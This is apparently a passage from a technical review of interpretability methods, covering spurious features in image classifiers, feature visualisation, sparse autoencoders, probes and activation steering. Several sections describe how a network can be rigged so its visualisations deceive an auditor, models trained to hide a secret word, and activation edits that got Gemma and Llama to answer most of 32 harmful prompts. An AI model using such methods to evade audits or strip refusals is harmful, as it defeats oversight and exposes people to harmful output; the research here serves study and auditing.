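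SpuFix is a causal test of the kind Rumbelow recommends. It shows that the spurious directions supplied much of the score for feeders, canals and flags, but not why the network learned to use them.

The training pictures are a good explanation in the hummingbird case. The team found that the feeder was visible in 15% of them and partly visible in another 15%. Networks also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird". A lack of suitable labels can't explain that mistake, because "bee" is an ImageNet label.

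Other features lead to similar errors. Networks labelled graffiti "freight car" and a grasshopper among leaves "koala". Ordinary tests would miss the graffiti error because ImageNet has no graffiti class, but they could reveal that networks label many fountains "fireboat", since ImageNet has classes for both. Training pictures of both classes contain jets of water, but the jets appear more often in the fireboat pictures.

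The puck is an extreme case because most pictures labelled "puck" show hockey players, and in many of them the puck is tiny or invisible. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck is. Their photographs don't quite establish this, because the players alone may be enough to produce the label even if a visible puck would raise the score further. A picture of a puck by itself would be a better test. Relying on the players also improves the network's ordinary accuracy, since cropping removes the puck from some test pictures.

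### Searching a generator for confident answers

Photographs can reveal only the mistakes that someone's camera has happened to capture. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, search the output of an image generator instead. The generator turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture. The user chooses a label and a target confidence, and the method samples values of z with probability proportional to

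p(z) × exp[−(confidence − target)² ÷ (2 × 0.05²)]

Here p(z) is how often the generator would normally use that z, so it is higher for typical pictures. The exponential is higher for pictures closer to the target confidence. With a target of 100%, it is 0.61 for a picture with 95% confidence, 0.14 at 90% and 0.0003 at 80%. The method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that moves from one z to another and tends to accept moves that raise the product.

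To test a classifier on classes it had not seen, the team trained it on the handwritten digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and trained an image generator on 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. For each of the classifier's five labels, the search found generated images that the classifier assigned to that label with an average confidence between 97.6% and 99.5%.

These averages mainly show that the search worked, because it was designed to find confident answers. They don't measure how often an unseen digit gets a confident answer. Even if only one generated picture in 10,000 got one, a successful search could still produce an average of 99%.

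The generator may also produce pictures that belong to the wrong class. If it draws a 4 badly, the result may look like a 9, and "9" would then be a reasonable label. A search for images the classifier confidently labels "9" will favour such pictures.

Booth and colleagues report that few of the digit labels made intuitive sense, but that some results for clothing did. A classifier trained without sneakers labelled them as sandals and ankle boots. It also confidently labelled some bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots, which is harder to understand.

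They argue that ordinary testing would have missed the problem with bags, because a table of errors on the test set shows no bags labelled "ankle boot". But that table appears to come from a classifier trained on all ten kinds of clothing, including bags. A fairer test would be to run the five-label classifier on the real test pictures of bags and count how many it labels "ankle boot".

The team also used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. They added cones, removed the cubes, and searched for scenes in which an existing classifier confidently detected one cube. The average confidence was 98.3%. Similar searches reached 95.9% for one cylinder and 96.9% for one sphere, so the classifier apparently confuses cones with all three familiar shapes.

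The team used an attribution map to confirm that the classifier was mistaking the cones for cubes. The cones may not be responsible in every scene, though. When the team left out both cubes and cones, the search still found scenes that the classifier was, on average, 92.9% confident contained one cube.

Researchers can also run a more direct check on computer-drawn scenes by deleting an object and redrawing the scene, which avoids the grey patch that a deletion test leaves on a photograph. The classifier classified a scene with only cylinders and cubes as containing one sphere, with 97.1% confidence. Deleting a small red cylinder reduced that confidence to 0.1%.

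No CLEVR training picture contains a cone, so the classifier could not have learned from those pictures to associate cones with cubes. It never had to tell the two shapes apart during training. Correcting the cone error would probably require adding pictures to the training set, while removing some might correct the feeder error.

### Optimising an image for a label

A researcher can also create an image from the network alone. The procedure starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for a label, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

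new image = old image + step size × gradient of the score

It then repeats this many times. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported in the Google blog post *Inceptionism* that the method works poorly by itself but much better when the image is constrained to be statistically similar to natural pictures, for example by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for a network's "dumbbell" class, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is plausible, but they did not report checking the training pictures.

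The images show that adding an arm probably raised the "dumbbell" score. They also contained dumbbells, so they don't show that an arm alone is enough for the label. Photographs of arms without dumbbells would test that, and photographs of dumbbells on a rack would test whether the network needs the arm.

### Whether optimised images can be trusted

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that optimised images, which they call feature visualisations, can be badly misleading. To prove that this is possible, they modified a network so that its images had nothing to do with how it labels photographs. In one example, they replaced the score for "feather" with

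max(0, doughnut score − kE) + max(0, feather score − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number and E comes from a small detector that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. For a photograph, the doughnut part is zero and the network scores feathers as before. During optimisation, the feather part is zero, so the procedure produces a doughnut. They did this for every label in the network, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

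They achieved a similar effect without a detector by making all 512 units of one ResNet-50 layer produce nearly the same image, with no change in accuracy. A developer with something to hide could therefore deceive an outside auditor who relied on these images.

Most networks have not been sabotaged, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary one, Inception-V1. They reasoned that a good image of a cat should produce similar activations to photographs of cats. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between activations and rescaled it:

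similarity = (S − S_different) ÷ (S_same − S_different)

S compares the optimised image with photographs of its class, S_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and S_different compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means the image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more closely than photographs of a different class do.

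The similarity between the image and the photographs was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network may therefore process them differently before giving them the same label. This is more worrying than the sabotage because it happened in a standard network.

An optimised image shows roughly where a score is highest, but many different functions can have the same highest point. Suppose a score ranges from 0 to 1, and a researcher knows which images score highest and lowest. If the researcher guesses 0.5 for any other image, the guess will be wrong by at most 0.5. In the paper's final argument, Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error from this information alone, even if the researcher knows that the function is a neural network.

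In the dumbbell case, the same image with an arm could come from a network that scores a bare dumbbell at 0.99 or from one that scores it at 0.01. The proof concerns guarantees, so it doesn't mean that optimised images are usually misleading. The recommendation that follows, to use them to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, seems sensible.

### More natural activations

Tagade and Rumbelow replied with a method designed to produce more natural activations. It starts from an image to which the classifier assigns roughly equal probabilities for every label. It then adjusts the pixels to raise the score for one label, while penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also keeps resizing, rotating and shifting the image at random, so that the result can't depend on a fragile arrangement of pixels.

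The goal was to synthesise a prototype whose activations are closer to the class average than those of individual photographs. The test used 100 photographs from each of 11 ImageNet classes.

| Measure | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the prototype was closer to the average, by distance | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |
| Layers where it was closer, by rank correlation | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |
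| Average correlation with the class average: prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Average correlation: photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average correlation: photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Geirhos and colleagues' formula would convert these averages to a similarity of about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for InceptionV1. The new images also did much better than those from an existing method, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61, compared with 0.22 to 0.33, for mosquito nets, Alaskan malamutes and flutes.

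However, Geirhos and colleagues compared the optimised image with individual photographs, while Tagade and Rumbelow compared it with an average of 100 photographs. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each photograph, so an image that combines the typical features of a class could easily be closer to the average than a real photograph is. Photographs of other classes also reached a correlation of about 0.4, so much of the correlation has little to do with the class.

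Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of resizing, rotation and shifting and kept the one with the highest correlation, the same measure they used to evaluate the method. This could have inflated their scores, but it probably doesn't explain the main result. They tuned the settings on goldfish, which were not among the 11 test classes. They also used only ResNet-18 for tuning, yet InceptionV1 did at least as well as ResNet-18.

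They acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with deliberately sabotaged networks. In response to the mathematical argument, they point out that test sets have the same weakness, since two networks can agree on every test picture and disagree on the next one. But unlike a single image with an extreme score, a test set supports a statistical estimate, because it contains many examples of the pictures a network is likely to be given.

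### From a prototype to a test with photographs

Tagade and Rumbelow used their prototypes to form hypotheses, which they then tested on photographs. The ResNet-18 prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more accurately on lighter-skinned people. It did, with 72.5% accuracy compared with 60% for darker-skinned people.

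The evidence is weak because the samples were small. The paper reports 50 photographs per group, but 72.5% of 50 isn't a whole number. Forty per group would fit both percentages, with 29 and 24 correct answers. With either sample size, a gap at least this large would appear roughly 20% to 25% of the time even if the network were equally accurate for both groups.

They also noticed that the face was much fainter in the prototype for "mortarboard", the flat cap worn at graduations. They predicted that the network would confuse mortarboards with gowns when a face was present. Accuracy was 92.3% for mortarboards without faces and 70.5% for those with faces, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 5% to 25%.

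The photographs with faces contained no gowns, so this is close to the feeder test. A face seems to count towards "academic gown", but with an average of 25%, it probably isn't usually enough to decide the label. The photographs may also differ in other ways, such as how much of the picture the cap fills. Covering the faces in the same photographs would help check this, although the cover could have its own effect.

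Tagade and Rumbelow say that they inspected ImageNet's training pictures and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented, but they give no counts. They recommend retraining the network on more varied pictures but do not report trying it.

### Realism, coverage and guesswork

The three kinds of image have different strengths.

| Kind of image | Realism | Coverage | What the researcher has to guess or choose |
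|---|---|---|---|
| Collected photographs | Real scenes | Only what the collection contains | Which recurring object is the spurious feature |
| Generator samples | As good as the generator | Rare cases, if the generator can produce them | Which classes to include and what confidence to look for |
| Optimised images | Usually unlike photographs | Any label, but mainly whatever raises its score most | Which constraints to use and what the image shows |

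Photographs are the most convincing evidence of a mistake, but finding them can require knowing what to look for. OpenImages had so few hummingbird feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues searched Flickr for "hummingbird feeder". Their results also depend on how they found the candidate features. Salient ImageNet, an earlier search that examined individual activations instead of directions, reported no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

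A generator can produce cases that no one has photographed. However, Booth and colleagues say their method currently works only for generators with few input numbers, and they used five for digits and clothing. They also warn that a search that finds no mistakes doesn't prove there are none.

The guesses matter less when a researcher combines methods. Neuhaus and colleagues used optimised images to choose candidate spurious features and photographs to test them, so a misleading image would mostly have wasted their time. They could still have missed a real spurious feature if a misleading image kept it off the list of candidates.

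### Whether the training data is responsible

A network might label a bird feeder "hummingbird" because of its training pictures, its architecture or its training method, or because it has no better label to give. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the training pictures, partly because four different networks made the same mistakes. But they selected photographs on which these networks agreed, so some of the agreement comes from the selection.

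Networks that were not used to choose the photographs provide better evidence. The team measured each network's AUC. Here, this is the chance that the network gives a class's label a higher probability on a real test picture of that class than on a photograph with only the spurious feature. A network that ignored spurious features should score close to 1. The table gives averages over the 100 classes, including those for networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21K.

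| Training data | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 0.850 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet-21K, then the 1,000 classes | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| ImageNet-21K only | 0.931 | 0.943 |

ImageNet-21K has separate labels for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it can learn to tell them apart from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. The networks in the middle row are the most informative because they have the same 1,000 labels as those in the top row, so they can't have improved by predicting "bird feeder". Their earlier training must have changed something else, probably their features.

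This makes the training data a likely cause, but ImageNet-21K also has about ten times as many pictures, which could improve a network's features in general. Neuhaus and colleagues observed that the gains seemed to depend on whether the larger dataset labelled the spurious feature separately, which supports the explanation that the separate labels helped. But networks trained with a "flag" label still had difficulty with flagpoles.

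The pattern also has exceptions. The paper's table shows the average for Swin-L rising from 0.820 to 0.898 when training continued on the 1,000 classes, although the text says that Swin networks got worse, like the others.

Architecture and training method also matter. Ordinary networks trained only on the 1,000 classes had the same pictures available, but their averages ranged from 0.748 for a ResNet-101 to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, a transformer. Transformers as a group had no clear advantage over older designs.

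A classifier can also have a high AUC while making frequent errors. ConvNeXt-L labeled most of the handwriting photographs "quill", but its AUC for that class was still 0.93 because it was even more confident about real quills.

The lack of a better label probably explains more of the digit results than the hummingbird ones. A classifier with five labels has to assign one of them to a 4. A network with 1,000 labels must also assign one, but an even split would give each label only 0.1%, far below the 57% average for "hummingbird" on images of feeders. Researchers should also check whether the raw score for "hummingbird" is as high for a feeder as for a real bird.

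### Changing the training pictures

Inspecting the training pictures can show that feeders and hummingbirds often appear together, but the network could have learned the error from something else. For example, parts of the feeder look like flowers, and many hummingbird pictures also contain flowers. A more direct test would be to change the training pictures and retrain the network.

A researcher could remove every hummingbird picture that shows all or part of a feeder and train a network on the remaining data. If the class has 1,300 training pictures, the percentages reported by Neuhaus and colleagues imply that about 195 show the feeder and another 195 show part of it. The researcher would train a second network after removing 390 hummingbird pictures without feeders instead, since having fewer hummingbirds could reduce the number of "hummingbird" labels by itself. Both networks would then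 label the same feeder photographs, which the researcher should collect without looking at any network's output.

If the network trained without feeder pictures labels far fewer of the images "hummingbird", the feeder pictures helped cause the error. If both networks make the mistake equally often, flowers or something else may be responsible. Each version should be trained several times from different random starting points, because a single pair of networks could differ by chance.

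Neuhaus and colleagues considered removing such pictures or giving them less weight. They decided that finding them in every affected class would take too much labelling, so they developed SpuFix instead. The experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo needed no such labelling because the researchers had planted the backgrounds themselves, but planted features may be easier to learn than natural ones.

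An error can also come from the data and the training method together. Developers often crop training pictures at random to add variety. A crop of a hummingbird picture may contain only the feeder but keep the label "hummingbird", which trains the network to label feeders as hummingbirds. To test whether cropping contributes to the error, a researcher could train on the same pictures with crops that always include the bird.

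### Vision-language models

More recent audits have examined models that give written answers to questions about images. *SpurLens* (2025) presents an automated system that proposes spurious features for an object and measures how their presence or absence affects a model's performance. The paper found that these models were still highly susceptible to spurious features for classes from ImageNet and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The system works best with large, varied image collections, because each feature must appear often enough to be tested.

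*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) uses four-option multiple-choice questions. Its main prompt tells the model to reply with only the letter of its answer. Another prompt warns the model about spurious features and asks it to describe any it finds before answering. Testing absent objects in this format would require a "none of these" option.

These audits make it easier to find errors than to explain them. *SpurLens* can identify when a model relies on a spurious feature, but not why. Retraining one of these models to find the cause would be a much larger task than retraining a ResNet-50. Training a smaller model on edited pictures and captions would be more practical, but its errors might have different causes from the larger model's.

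## Feature dictionaries and probes on inputs unlike those they were fitted to

Unlike the plain gradient, sparse autoencoders and linear probes depend on training data of their own, because researchers have to fit them to a sample of the network's activations. If that sample included no activations from panda pictures, a tool fitted to it may describe a panda picture wrongly even when the network classifies the picture correctly.

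A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as

ĥ = Wz + b

where each column of W is the direction of one feature and b is a fixed offset. Together, the columns form the dictionary. Training keeps ĥ close to h on average while allowing only a few active features. A direction that rarely appears in the sample adds little to the average error, so the dictionary may leave it out.

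### The faithfulness gap

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how badly a dictionary fits new activations. It starts with the second-moment matrix M of the activation vector h, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of hᵢ × hⱼ over a set of inputs. Each eigenvalue λ of M is the average squared activation along the direction of its eigenvector.

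The r directions with the largest eigenvalues span what the team calls the active subspace. The r strongest directions in the dictionary span the explainer subspace. For any subspace, a matrix called a projector, P, keeps the part of an activation that lies inside it and discards the rest. The faithfulness gap is

gap = ‖P_new − P_dict‖

where P_new belongs to the active subspace on the new inputs and P_dict to the dictionary. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are at right angles.

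The first proposition limits how far the active subspace can move between the fitting data and the new inputs:

‖P_new − P_fit‖ ≤ (2 ÷ g_fit) × ‖M_new − M_fit‖

Here g_fit is the difference between the rth and (r+1)th eigenvalues of M_fit, which the proposition assumes is positive. The limit grows as g_fit shrinks because a small change in the data can swap the eigenvectors of two almost equal eigenvalues. The proposition applies to the dictionary as stated only if the explainer subspace matches the active subspace on the fitting data. Otherwise, the limit must also include the distance between the two subspaces.

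The second proposition connects the gap to the activation that the explainer subspace misses. The loss is the average squared length of the part outside the subspace, and the extra loss is the amount above the lowest loss that any r directions could achieve:

(g_new ÷ 2) × gap² ≤ extra loss ≤ [(λ₁ − λ_d) ÷ 2] × gap²

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new, and g_new must be positive. Both subspaces have r dimensions, so a dictionary that misses part of an active direction must cover an equal part of a weaker one. The loss from this swap is at least g_new and at most λ₁ − λ_d.

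### A direction that was almost silent

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first measures body shape and is 2 for bears and −2 for birds. The second is 3 if the animal has dark patches around its eyes and 0 otherwise. In the fitting data, only one picture in 900 shows an animal with such patches, and it is a bear. For pandas, the first activation is 1 or −1, depending on the pose, and the second is always 3.

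| Pictures | Average squared body-shape activation | Average squared eye-patch activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | 4 | 0.01 |
| Pandas | 1 | 9 |

The product of the two activations averages about zero in both sets, so these averages are the eigenvalues. With r = 1, the active direction is body shape in the fitting data and eye patches for pandas. A dictionary that contains only the body-shape direction has a gap of √2, or about 1.41, the largest possible here. Its loss on the pandas is 9, compared with 1 for the best single direction, so the extra loss is 8. Both limits in the second proposition also equal 8, because with two directions there is only one possible swap. The first proposition's upper limit on the gap is 4.75, which is correct but uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible gap.

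Suppose the network computes its bear score as the first activation plus twice the second. A panda with activations (1, 3) scores 7. The dictionary reconstructs it as (1, 0), which scores 1. An explanation based on this dictionary would attribute the score to body shape and omit the eye patches, which contributed six of the seven points.

If the bear score did not depend on the eye patches, the gap would still be 1.41, even though the dictionary would have missed nothing that affected the answer. The gap measures where the new activations are large, which may differ from what the network uses, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The name "faithfulness gap" therefore somewhat overstates what is measured.

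### Realigning the dictionary

The team trained a small artificial network and a sparse autoencoder on one distribution, then gradually rotated and stretched the input distribution. The gap and the reconstruction error rose together, as the theory predicts.

They then tested two small, older language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, on three kinds of shift: web text newer than the models' training data, financial filings, and adversarial prompts that tend to make models give false answers. They used sparse autoencoders and *transcoders*, which encode the input to part of a network and reconstruct that part's output.

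With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.3, and two random subspaces of this size in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a gap of about 10.8. The gap between the GPT-2 transcoder and the active subspace was 5.9 on the transcoder's fitting data, 6.2 on newer web text, 9.8 on financial filings and 10.0 on adversarial prompts. The sparse autoencoder's gap was already 9.8 on its fitting data. The assumption that the dictionary starts out aligned therefore seems reasonable for the transcoder but not for the sparse autoencoder. A large gap doesn't prove that features are missing, because a dictionary with 24,576 directions can cover far more than the 64 dimensions being compared.

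The correction, called the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, has two steps. The first rotates the dictionary into the active subspace of the new inputs, using the rotation that changes the dictionary least. The second adjusts the decoder to reconstruct the new activations more accurately, while penalizing drift from the result of the first step. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features at the same strengths.

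This can change what a feature means. In the two-activation example, the first step would turn the dictionary's only direction from body shape to eye patches. The encoder would still measure body shape, so the feature would respond to body shape but stand for eye patches. Lim and colleagues note that keeping the feature strengths does not guarantee that the features keep their meaning.

Each explanation's score is the fall in the model's score for its predicted word after removing the 32 most important features from the reconstruction, divided by the fall after removing every feature. The table gives the results for GPT-2, where higher scores count as better.

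| New text | Tool | Unchanged | Retrained on the new text | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer web text | Transcoder | 1.017 | 1.118 | 1.494 |
| Financial filings | Transcoder | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.618 |
| Adversarial prompts | Transcoder | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.963 |
| Newer web text | Sparse autoencoder | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| Financial filings | Sparse autoencoder | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
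| Adversarial prompts | Sparse autoencoder | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 |

Realignment scored best in every comparison in the table and took half a second, while retraining took about 39 minutes. The gains over retraining were large for transcoders but small for sparse autoencoders. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, realignment raised a sparse autoencoder's score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

On one prompt, GPT-2 was about to produce the word "American". With the original dictionary, the three selected features favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55 (the sum of their average-difference scores). After realignment, they favoured nationalities by 1.39. The theory predicts this kind of error, but this is a single example.

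The evidence that the gap causes the errors is weaker. For the GPT-2 transcoder on adversarial prompts, the first step alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step alone reduced the gap only to 5.88 but raised the score to 0.85. Both steps together gave a gap of 1.59 and a score of 0.96. A smaller gap evidently doesn't ensure a more faithful explanation. The team also chose its settings separately for each kind of text, partly by this score. That may have favoured its method, even though the final test used different prompts.

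### Features and probes on new kinds of text

A dictionary can contain a useful feature that researchers fail to find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the language model Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, and compared these features with an ordinary linear probe. On other SQuAD examples, the best single features were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%.

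The next tests used the same features on other datasets. One dataset contained equations, some of which required a variable whose value was not given. In a late layer, several features and the probe did well on this dataset. On another set of short passages, a few features matched the probe. The features and the probe both did badly on yes/no questions. On questions about celebrities, the probe did badly, but some features did considerably better.

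In an earlier layer, the team found good features for the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but these weren't the features they had selected using SQuAD. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The failure therefore came at least partly from the choice of features rather than from the dictionary. A researcher who used zebras to pick a "striped animal" feature could likewise choose one that fails on an unfamiliar striped animal, even if the dictionary contained a better one.

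Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For eight tasks, they tested the probes on 300 examples that differed from the training text. They changed the language in three of these tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used harder tests of grammar and logical entailment in the other two. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than a probe on the sparse autoencoder's features.

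Spurious features explain some of this. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the eight selected features included one for materials used in scientific experiments. When the team kept only the feature that another language model ranked as most relevant, the AUC on the changed text rose by 0.024. The same procedure raised the AUC by 0.052 on the entailment task. Readable features make this kind of repair possible, but the researchers could also find spurious correlations with simpler methods.

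In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in prompts. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples that combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with harmless uses of harmful text and ways of disguising harmful requests that were both absent from the training set.

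The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new set. No single sparse autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it and worked on similar test prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new set. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Training a probe on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. The reconstruction had evidently dropped information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but helped with new ones. This is the most direct evidence here that a dictionary can fail on inputs where the network's own representation still works.

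However, the linear probe might have done worse on new prompts if the team had not cleaned the data. While inspecting an early version, they found a feature for question marks and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Before the final comparison, they removed this and other formatting differences that the probe could have learned as shortcuts.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why the sparse features transferred poorly. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary could not represent it with a small set of features. The dictionary may also lack some of the right directions, or represent spurious correlations just as clearly as the real signal.

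Low reconstruction error doesn't rule these problems out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data generated from known features, so the recovered features could be compared with the true ones. In the conference version, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A dictionary can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with the wrong features, and those features may combine differently on new inputs.

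### Separating the dictionary's errors from the network's

None of these studies tested a sparse autoencoder on a vision model with pictures from held-out classes. Their results make similar failures plausible on pictures of pandas, but image networks may behave differently, and a change of language is a different kind of shift from a new object.

Researchers could test how sparse autoencoders handle a class they were not fitted to by using two image networks, one trained with pandas and one without. For each network, they would fit one autoencoder to activations from a set of pictures that includes pandas, and another to an equal number of activations from a set that does not. They would then replace the network's activations for new panda pictures with each autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the network.

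Suppose the replacement changes the top label for 30% of pandas when the dictionary was fitted without pandas, and for 5% when it was fitted with them. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. Repeating the comparison with the other network would show whether the dictionary's errors are worse when the network is also unfamiliar with pandas. The test needs no correct labels because it compares each network's top label after the replacement with its top label before.

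This would still measure only how much of the relevant information the dictionary preserves. A dictionary could preserve every answer and still split the panda into features that have little to do with how the network represents it.

### Regions around observed activations

A probe also depends on which cases its builders thought to include. Rumbelow gives the example of a harmfulness probe that works well on every kind of harm in its training and test data but misses a kind that nobody thought of. She therefore favours methods that look for structure without labels.

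Rumbelow's method, described in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), divides the space of possible activations into regions rather than breaking each activation into a sum of features. Each region is built around an exemplar, which is an activation that the model produced.

The procedure subtracts a fixed centre from every activation and rescales the result to length one, so only direction matters. The first activation becomes an exemplar. Each later activation joins the region of the nearest exemplar if that exemplar is close enough, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The user sets the distance threshold as a percentile of the distances in a sample of activations. The process normally stops when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

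In the earlier example, with the centre at (0, 0) and a threshold of 30°, ordinary bears at (2, 0) and birds at (−2, 0) would each form a region. The rare bear with eye patches, at (2, 3), is 56° from the other bears, so it would start a new region. A panda at (1, 3) is only 15° from that bear, so it would join the same region. One rare picture is enough to create a region, but it may have little effect on a dictionary that minimises average error. The method can still miss a very rare direction if construction stops before that direction appears.

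Every new activation is assigned to the nearest region, however far away, just as the classifier assigns every image to one of its classes even when none fits. A researcher should therefore check how far the activation is from the region as well as which region it was assigned to.

Rumbelow avoided building regions around averages, partly because the model may never produce an activation that matches the average of real ones. Yet averages detected concepts better on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts in text. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.937 when it compared new activations with each region's average, and 0.832 when it used exemplars with the same threshold. The best comparable sparse autoencoder result was 0.911, and linear probes reached 0.946. The method also needed about a thousandth as much text as the sparse autoencoder. These scores don't measure generalisation to new kinds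 of text, because each concept's region came from labelled examples similar to the test examples.

The regions depend partly on the order in which the activations arrive. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same text in five different orders and matched regions across them. She devised a stability score that combines a region's size with how closely its members agree in direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, and between matched regions it averaged 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth with the highest scores and 0.59 to 0.62 for the fifth with the lowest. Researchers can therefore use the score to set aside the least stable regions before interpreting the rest.

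One experiment came close to having a ground truth because it used 21 language models trained to hide a secret word. In 19 of them, Rumbelow found regions that the original model lacked and whose associated words related to the secret. She knew the secrets when she judged whether the words were related, so asking someone who didn't know them to guess would be a stronger test.

Rumbelow also changed the activations directly in two language models, Gemma and Llama. She moved the activations for 32 harmful prompts away from regions that contained only harmful prompts and towards regions that contained only harmless ones. Gemma then gave substantive answers to 28 of the prompts and Llama to 29. The regions evidently capture something that affects refusal. It is less clear whether refusal works through these particular regions, because other directions that separate the two kinds of prompt might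 have had the same effect. Rumbelow cautions that her causal experiments are not yet conclusive, and that seems right here too.

### Changing an activation to test an explanation

Researchers can intervene on activations in several ways. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations, and *ablation* removes their component along a chosen direction. *Patching* replaces some or all of the activations for one input with those for another.

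Like deletion, these tests work on unseen classes. Removing the eye-patch component from the panda at (1, 3) leaves (1, 0), and the bear score falls from 7 to 1. This shows that the component raised the score for that picture in that network. A researcher can also compare this fall with the one predicted from the dictionary. The two would differ if the dictionary attributed the score to body shape alone.

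Ablating a feature doesn't show that its name is accurate. A feature that researchers call "stripes" because zebras activate it might respond to any sharp contrast between black and white, including a panda's. Ablating it could lower the panda's zebra score whether it detects stripes or contrast. To check the name, researchers would need to vary stripes and contrast separately in the pictures.

The altered activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces, much as a grey patch makes a picture unfamiliar. In the example, adding 20 to the panda's second activation gives (1, 23) and would raise the bear score to 47, but no picture produces that combination of activations. In a real network, later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal nothing about pandas.

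*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features connected with refusal made a model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs. Performance may have dropped because the amplification produced activations unfamiliar to the model, or because the features had useful functions besides controlling refusal.

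The scores for realigned dictionaries have the same weakness. Lim and colleagues compared the effect of removing 32 features with that of removing all of them, but a reconstruction with no features is probably unlike the activations for any real text. Many of the dictionaries' scores are above 1, which means that removing 32 features lowered the word's score more than removing all of them did. This can happen if the remaining features lower the word's score, but it makes a higher dictionary score harder to interpret as a sign of a more faithful explanation.

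Patching between real inputs reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because values taken from real pictures can still form a combination that is absent from the fitting data. For example, copying the panda's eye-patch activation into an ordinary bear gives (2, 3), which matches the rare bear in the fitting data, but copying the ordinary bear's value into the panda gives (1, 0), which matches nothing there.

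A researcher can check this by measuring how far the altered activations are from observed ones, and the measure should include length as well as direction. Exemplar Partitioning rescales every activation to length one, so it would treat (200, 0) as identical to an ordinary bear's activation at (2, 0). For a panda, the researcher should compare the altered activations with those from unaltered panda pictures as well as familiar pictures, since the panda's activations may have been unusual before anyone changed them.

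Random directions can serve as a control, like the second grey patch in a deletion test. If removing equally large components along random directions lowers the bear score almost as much as ablating the eye-patch direction, most of the fall may come from disturbing the network. Testing small changes of several sizes also helps, because an effect that appears only under very strong steering is more likely to come from unfamiliar activations.
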